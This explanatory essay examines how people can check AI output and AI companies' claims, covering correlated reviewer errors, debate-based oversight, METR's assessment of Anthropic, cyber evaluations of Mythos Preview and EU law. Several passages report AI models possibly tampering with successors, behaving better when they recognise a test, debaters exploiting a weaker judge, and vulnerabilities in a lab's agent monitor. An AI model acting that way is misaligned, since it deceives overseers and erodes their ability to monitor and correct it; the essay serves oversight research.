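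The prediction is weaker for claims that depend on facts outside the document, such as whether a drug works, and Cunningham expects reputation to become more important for those. The county's speed-limit memo contains both kinds of claim. An AI reviewer could detect that the script drops collisions with a blank severity field. It could also find the speed bumps if it can get past the journal's paywall. But it couldn't find out that the county picked its forty streets after an unusually bad year unless somebody told it. AI reviewers can provide the skill and time for checking, but people may still have to give them access to the information they need.

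### Two reviewers with one blind spot

A checklist with three companies' models on it looks like three separate checks. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same errors, both will miss 20 percent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between:

share that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

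Here *m* is the share each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

There are good reasons to expect different models' errors to be highly correlated, since companies train their models in similar ways on much of the same text. Liu, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that if the training data consistently contain an error, a model will repeat it no matter how many times people ask, and a second AI can't supply the missing facts.

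*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated errors were among three models from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better answer in 400 pairs. The models agreed with the reference choice 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. At that correlation, about 13 percent of errors would get past both reviewers in the example.

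The same researchers convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, because top models from different companies were about as correlated with each other (0.42) as three versions of Google's Gemini were (0.40). Small open models made quite different mistakes from the top ones, but they also made far more mistakes. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often (91.5 percent) than that of the three top models alone (93.3 percent).

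Mistakes in the reference choices could explain some of this. If 4 percent of them were wrong, three perfect judges would all seem to err on the same 4 percent of pairs, and two of the real judges erred together on only about 5 percent. When Hossain and colleagues flipped some of the reference choices at random, the correlation hardly changed. But they tested a panel of weaker models, which were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong reference choices would have made little difference.

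Other studies also find that different models tend to make similar errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent votes on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and older Claude and Gemini models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, the human figure comes from a different study, and an event that nobody expected makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation between their errors.

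Reading a model's internal activity instead of its written verdict may make checks more accurate without making them more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that this method reduced the share of false claims on which two models wrongly agreed from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The share fell because the internal readings were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

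### A second opinion from another model

AI reviewers that tend to miss the same errors can still be useful. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent.

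In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but 35 of these were the same, so together they found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent) and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 54. GPT-5.4 may also just have been the better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The 56.7 percent was the best result among several repeats, and the lowest was 44.7 percent.

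Claude did clearly worse when it took a second pass in the same conversation than when it did a single review in a new session. It scored 21.7 percent compared with 28.6 percent on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms. Asking the model to look again in the same conversation is probably the easiest way for an ordinary user to request a check.

False alarms are a particular problem for lay readers, who may not be able to tell which warnings to act on. More than two-thirds of the problems GPT-5.4 reported matched none of the planted errors, though some may have been real faults that nobody had planted. Both models are now out of date, and stronger ones would probably find more errors.

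### Filtering proofs for experts

AI reviewers can screen work for human experts instead of giving the final verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system that filters out bad mathematical proofs before experts see them. Correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so losing one is a serious loss. The researchers therefore limit the share of valid proofs the filter may reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

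OSVerify separates finding possible errors from judging them. First, a model looks for mistakes in the whole proof, then in each half, then in each quarter. A second step checks each suspected mistake separately, 16 times, to judge whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. If enough of these checks confirm any one mistake, OSVerify rejects the proof. The same model was much better at judging a specific suspected mistake than a whole proof, scoring 0.90 compared with 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

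For the main tests, the researchers deliberately used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini. When at most 5 percent of valid proofs could be lost, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b left experts with 46 percent fewer invalid proofs on average than having the model vote on whole proofs. Extra training increased the reduction to 57 percent.

The saving was smaller on research-level problems. Suppose experts receive 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are valid. At the rates in the study, they would read 647 proofs after simple voting and 431 after OSVerify, and would find 19 valid ones either way. Even with OSVerify, they would read about 22 invalid proofs for each valid one. The researchers also set the cut-off using the same valid proofs they tested on, so a filter in real use might reject more than 5 percent of valid proofs.

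With more capable models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after correction. OSVerify also found a mistake in a number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. Those rounds used two of the best models but were evidently far from 12 independent checks. How people organise a review may matter as much as which model they use.

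### Finding where an agent went wrong

When an AI agent fails a task that takes dozens of steps, a reviewer has to work out which step caused the failure. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from July, tests whether models can do this. It contains 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, created by replaying successful runs up to some point, inserting an error and letting the agent carry on. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure.

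Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether three models could find the faulty step in 311 runs in which an agent plays a text-based game for 30 steps. In one run, the agent says that a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. GPT-4.1 picked the faulty step in 58.8 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 percent and o3 in 56.3 percent. A random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

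But a simple program that scored the wording of each step separately found the faulty step every time. It couldn't compare one step with another, so something in the wording must have revealed the errors. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers also scored almost 100 percent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step.

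*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes single-agent runs like these as nearly solved. Newer systems may be that good, but a high score on this part of the benchmark is poor evidence that a model checks one step against another. Anyone who chooses an AI reviewer by its published score could make the same mistake as a reader who trusts a report because it is polished.

### Giving a weaker judge an easier job

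AI safety researchers study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. In most proposals, AI does part of the checking, but a person or a weaker model makes the final judgment.

A model can help people check work by writing a critique that lists possible flaws, leaving them to decide which are real. Zhang and colleagues' paper on interactive proofs cites Saunders et al. (2022), who found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. It also cites Kirchner et al. (2024), who trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, and found that people in a hurry could check them more easily too. Splitting the work into small steps has been less successful. When Saunders et al. (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument, the judges caught some bad arguments but disagreed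 so much about individual steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Irving et al. proposed this in 2018, hoping that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate in experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the people started with a mistaken belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

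| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read a debate improved by 16 points to 57.6 percent correct, which is still not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The group started unusually low, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. Another group rose from 52 to 63 percent after reading debates, which makes a real effect more likely, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards brought no further improvement.

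Debate has a mixed record in earlier research too. In the studies Carro and colleagues review, it helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, it often did no better than letting the judge answer directly. Lay readers are often in the position of the judge who can't see the text, since an AI may know a literature they have never read. But debate may help less as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four oversight games. Debate did best in that analysis, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

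### When small checks are enough

Debate depends on the judge's impression of the arguments. The small checks in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* must instead have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers. If a correctly performed check would pass a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least *c*, then the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

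1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For the conference schedule that breaks one of its 100 requirements, *q* is 0.99 when the organiser checks one requirement at random. If the organiser performs 90 percent of checks correctly, the schedule passes each check with probability up to 0.991. The organiser would then need more than 300 passed checks to cut the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would find the conflict 99 percent of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Random checks are much more useful when a single error would show up in many places.

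Zhang and colleagues also studied one AI questioning another without following these rules. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On a much harder exam, it accepted 25 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones, so a reader could learn nothing useful from its approval.

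When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, Haiku accepted only 6 to 9 percent of them. Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often, possibly because they came on questions that both models found hard, but there were only 47 such mistakes.

### When to trust an AI's check

An AI reviewer can make a lay reader much less likely to receive a memo with a serious error. Suppose 10 percent of memos contain a serious error, and a reviewer misses 20 percent of the bad memos and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good ones. Then 2.3 percent of the memos that pass will contain a serious error. If memos must also pass a second, equally good reviewer, this falls to 0.5 percent when the two reviewers err independently, and to about 1.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

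But the reader still has to trust the reviewer, and can't tell from one memo how often the reviewer misses errors. Somebody has to test it on many documents with known errors, and publish how many it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples in this way to measure accuracy and find mistakes that several models share. Experts have to build the set, but one set can serve everyone who uses the reviewer.

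A good track record applies only to similar work, as Haiku's results on the harder exam show. It can also go out of date when authors adapt. An author who can run the checklist before publishing will keep revising until the document passes every item, and the reviewer won't be able to see any errors that remain. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI debaters, trained to win over a weaker AI judge, learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A fair test would therefore include documents that someone had already revised until they passed.

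Reviewers from rival companies help with conflicts of interest, since a company has little reason to go easy on a competitor's model. They may help a little with blind spots too. In Carro and colleagues' tests, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent on seven-judge panels that mixed different models, but didn't help panels of seven copies of one model. The judges on the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause.

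A different kind of evidence helps more than another language model. For the county's memo, a checker could run the script on ten made-up collisions or ask the planner how the county chose its forty streets.

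## Who can check what AI companies say about their own systems?

An AI company knows most of the facts about its own systems and can decide who else sees them. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that one of its models is exceptionally good at hacking, that its models pose little risk of a catastrophe, and that AI is speeding up its research. An outsider would need several things besides skill to check these claims.

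| What the checker needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The model | The company may use a stronger model internally than the one it sells |
| Internal records | The speed of research shows up in scores of unreleased models, staff numbers and computing budgets |
| Computing power | Rare failures may appear only in thousands of runs |
| Staff | Somebody has to tell a real ability from a flaw in the test |
| Freedom to publish | Without it, the public learns only what the company allows |

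Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, partly because a model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester can't learn from the model alone. Apollo Research is itself an outside tester and would benefit from more access, but the argument applies to any tester.

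### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, had much more inside access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, and the whole assessment took roughly half a person-year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw employee surveys and scores for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted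 access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. The team also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

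| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

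METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the estimate is right and the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR is also unsure how well benchmark scores reflect abilities outside the tests.

### What Anthropic removed

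Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether important findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

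Anyone can still look up the scores of released models, test those models again, and check how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis. But Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone would also fit a different explanation, that one model was a big jump and the underlying pace stayed the same. The scores of internal models rule that explanation out, but nobody outside the company can reproduce them. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but readers can't examine the analysis behind this finding because Anthropic redacted it.

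The public has to trust METR for those findings, and there are some good reasons to do so. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it arranged for a colleague without that conflict to review this person's work.

METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said those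 models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026) shows why it helps to check the evidence separately from the conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. One problem was that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no".

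People who had not seen the full assessment could still use the redacted public version. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the public version and Anthropic's written policy to argue that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra could make this argument only because Anthropic had published a definition of the threshold. Anthropic had said that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

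### Checking one model from outside and inside

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Critics suspected the company was exaggerating the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to determine from public evidence whether it was.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. The evidence on finding new weaknesses was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above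 it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations may have found more simply because they looked harder.

Epoch AI did its own analysis, but much of the data came from companies with a stake in the results. Four benchmarks account for a lot of the improvement. Anthropic built one of them, and Mythos Preview's 100 percent score on it comes from Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. Epoch AI also read several scores off published charts. One security company with access to Mythos Preview reported results on its internal benchmark, and Epoch AI could not confirm how the company had obtained them.

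Part of the public disagreement arose because people were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests used an early version that was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability, while the version that organisations received in April was much stronger. Outsiders who said the two companies' models were about equal had made a fair comparison, but it was based on the early version.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, could run Claude Mythos Preview itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

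The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can do this but not how reliably. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI also warns that its network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether it could break into a well-defended company.

| | METR | Epoch AI | AISI |
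|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly donors | Mainly donors, with some paid work for AI companies | British taxpayers |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's internal data and interviews | Published scores and reports | Its own tests of the model |
| Who grants access | Anthropic | Nobody, but others choose what to publish | Anthropic |
| Who can withdraw it | Anthropic | Companies can stop publishing | Anthropic can withhold its next model |

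None of the three depends on Anthropic for its budget, which meets one of NASA's conditions for independence. But METR and AISI could do their work only with Anthropic's cooperation. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could not continue the check alone. The Fermat proof used a computer borrowed from Anthropic, but this mattered less because anyone could rent another one.

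### How many tests does it take?

Some failures are too rare to show up in ten runs, or even a hundred. If a model fails in a share ε of runs, the formula for the planner's sample of collision records also gives *n*, the number of independent runs a tester needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs to find. Ten runs would miss it 99 percent of the time. But if customers used the model a million times a day, the failure would happen about 1,000 times a day.

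Running the tests can be expensive. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens in each attack on its test network. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, one run would cost up to $500 and 3,000 runs up to $1.5 million. Somebody also has to read the runs and recognise the failures, which would take 500 hours for 3,000 runs at ten minutes each. If the reader notices only half the failures, the tester needs about 6,000 runs, because the formula becomes 3/(ε*d*), where *d* is the chance that the reader notices a failure.

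The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how it behaves with customers. This is one reason evaluators want records of how a company's employees use its models, as well as a chance to test them.

### Differences too small to measure

Companies often claim that a new model is better than a rival's because it scored a few points higher on a benchmark. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asked how large such a difference has to be before it is likely to be real. For accuracy, Wang uses this minimum:

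smallest detectable difference = 2√(ε(1 − ε)/*n*)

Here ε is the share of questions a model gets wrong and *n* is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has only 198 difficult science questions, so a model that gets half of them wrong needs a lead of about 7 percentage points to be shown to be better than another. The published scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 5.7 points, which was too little to show which was better.

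Wang found that the difference between models was too small to detect, or borderline, in 15 of 64 comparisons (23 percent) on four benchmarks. It was large enough to detect in the other 49. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the count is weak evidence about today's leaderboards.

The formula is approximate because it allows for chance in one model's score but not the other's. For two models that answer the same questions, it is right if their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, which is close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found for three current models.

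Newer models make fewer errors, which reduces the smallest difference a benchmark can detect but also leaves less room for improvement. A model that gets 95 percent of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions right misses about ten. A better model would have to miss no more than three for their scores to distinguish the two. Companies can write harder or longer tests, but an outsider checking an old claim is limited to the same 198 questions.

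Wang also reports that typical improvements on 7 of 11 major benchmarks are too small to verify. That count is based on the smallest improvement in calibration that can be verified. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. On a benchmark with 14,042 questions, the minimum was 2.8 points for calibration but 0.6 for accuracy, so the seven benchmarks may still be useful for comparing accuracy.

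Calibration matters for medical AI because doctors need to know when to doubt it. Wang imagines a regulator that wants to measure calibration to within 2 points for each of ten groups of patients, the smallest with 5 percent of the total. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, the regulator would need about 1.25 million labelled images, more than the roughly 707,000 in three large collections. If it could choose cases by how confident the AI was, about 25,000 might be enough. Wang invented these requirements and the formulas give only rough sizes, but they show that better access can partly make up for a lack of data.

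### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving this access. It also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

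*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has too few people, and some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Most importantly, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

The last point is the most serious, and the dropped check on computing power supports it. The complaint about ties is also fair, although METR disclosed them itself and its reviews have been critical. METR can find errors and embarrass Anthropic by publishing them, but it can't make Anthropic disclose a file. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself said it could lose access in future because it criticized redactions.

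Even an auditor with legal powers would need a standard to audit against. Accountants can check a company's books against accounting rules, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standard claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue about what it means, and considers a private opinion from one excellent evaluator a poor substitute.

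OpenAI's first agreements with outside evaluators are with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilot exists but agrees that it doesn't keep the promise.

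Apollo Research has placed six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so much that the pilot could not reach a definite finding. If Apollo had not been allowed to say this, readers might have taken the lack of a finding as good news.

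Even limited access can reveal problems that outside tests would miss. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The first concern is real, because a description of how to get past a model's safeguards could do harm, and a thief who copied a dangerous model could run it without any safeguards.

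Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. If ten organisations held a company's secrets, an attacker would need to break into only the one with the weakest security.

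This is a good reason for evaluators to work on the company's premises and computers, as METR and OpenAI's assessors do, but a much weaker reason for keeping them out. Anthropic made most of the redactions in METR's assessment for a different reason, to avoid helping other AI developers. That may well be a safety concern, since faster competitors could leave less time for precautions. But a company would also want to avoid helping competitors for purely commercial reasons, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

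A government could look at the missing evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz, who accepts that some redactions were needed, endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would need technical staff to interpret the evidence.

### What European law allows

The European Commission can check a company's models without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a company. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, which helps if its own staff lack the skill or time.

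A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers give it the authority that Gyges says METR lacks, but they don't guarantee that the public will see more, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may be hard to apply to a model that only the company's own employees can use, which is the kind METR needed to know about.

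The Act separately covers the people who use AI in high-risk settings, such as hiring or deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output and stop them. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Employers and public bodies that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

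An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and for some systems to August 2028. Even then, making users aware of automation bias may not help much, since training did not prevent it in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. A company could tell every user about the bias and still sell a system whose errors most of them miss. An inspector would have to plant errors and count how many the users caught to find that out.

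## Does democracy need citizens who can check?

Inspectors can examine an AI model on the public's behalf, but the public then has to take their word for what they found. Citizens were in much the same position before AI. Few people who vote on energy policy could check a nuclear reactor's safety calculations. If democracies have managed without citizens who can check such things, it isn't obvious why they would need such citizens now.

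### Believing experts you can't check

Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this kind of trust can be rational. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a neighbour that the supposed remedy laetrile does not cure cancer. The neighbour has not done the research, could not do it, and might not understand it. But the neighbour may have good reasons to believe that the researcher has good reasons for the claim, and Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the neighbour's belief rational.

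These reasons are unusual because they are about the researcher, not laetrile. The case against laetrile gets no stronger when the neighbour hears of it. So a chain of people who believe each other must end with somebody who has the evidence itself.

Hardwig also argued that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. There is too much to know, so a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and make their own diagnosis. Lay people can still have good grounds for refusing to believe an expert, for example if the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more to lay people than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

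Experts depend on each other too. In one of Hardwig's examples, 99 physicists signed a paper about short-lived particles after their team looked through more than two million pictures to find 47 relevant events. No single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, and many of the physicists would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* accepts this dependence but rejects the claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence. On either view, a belief based on an expert's word is only as good as the expert's work.

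With an AI, it is harder to tell where the chain ends. If a chatbot accurately summarises a clinical trial, the chain ends with the people who ran it. An answer about a trial the chatbot made up has no evidence behind it, but may look the same. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) treats justification as spread across groups of people and examines how the use of language models threatens it.

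Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the common view that scientists can trust only agents they can hold accountable. AI applications are not such agents, so on this view scientists now depend on something they can't properly trust. But scientists also rely on thermometers because somebody has tested them, even though nobody can hold a thermometer accountable. A county can hold its planner responsible for an AI-written memo, but this helps only if the planner, or someone the planner has reason to trust, has tested the AI on similar work.

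### Choosing whom to believe

The neighbour still has to tell a good researcher from a quack. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two supposed experts disagree. The table applies them to AI.

| Evidence | With a human expert | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | An expert who can answer every objection may know more | A chatbot can answer every objection whether or not it is right |
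| Agreement | Other experts hold the same view | Other chatbots and web pages may repeat the same mistake |
| Appraisals by other experts | Colleagues' opinions, degrees and licences | Test results, which mean more if the tester is independent |
| Interests and biases | The expert earns money from one side | The company's interests may be clear, but not how they affect an answer |
| Track record | Past predictions came true or past repairs worked | Useful for similar tasks, until the company changes the model |

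Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too. AI now makes such replies almost effortless to produce, and it can also display what looks like careful thought. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people who see a chatbot's step-by-step reasoning come to regard it as more humanlike and as knowing better than they do, and then defer to it.

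A track record is probably the best evidence on the list. Goldman gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse on a particular day in 2130. Ordinary people can't check the calculation now, but anyone in the right place on that day can see whether it happens. In one respect AI is easier to test than a human expert, because researchers can ask a chatbot questions with known answers, which a juror can't do with an expert witness.

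A second adviser's agreement is evidence only if that adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and an adviser is right 90 percent of the time. If a second, equally accurate adviser with independent errors gives the same answer, the chance that the answer is right rises to about 99 percent. If the second adviser just repeats the first, the chance stays at 90 percent. Goldman compares this to a guru whose slavish followers, however many, add no evidence for what the guru believes. If the advisers are two AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, the average that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, agreement raises the chance to only about 93 percent.

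Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, asked whether ordinary citizens can judge scientists well enough for democracy to work. They need to judge three things about a scientist:

- **Expertise:** whether the scientist has relevant training, publishes research in the field, and has the respect of others who do.
- **Honesty:** whether the scientist has conflicts of interest, or has faked data or quoted people misleadingly.
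- **Responsibility:** whether the scientist shares data, submits work to peer review and responds to criticism.

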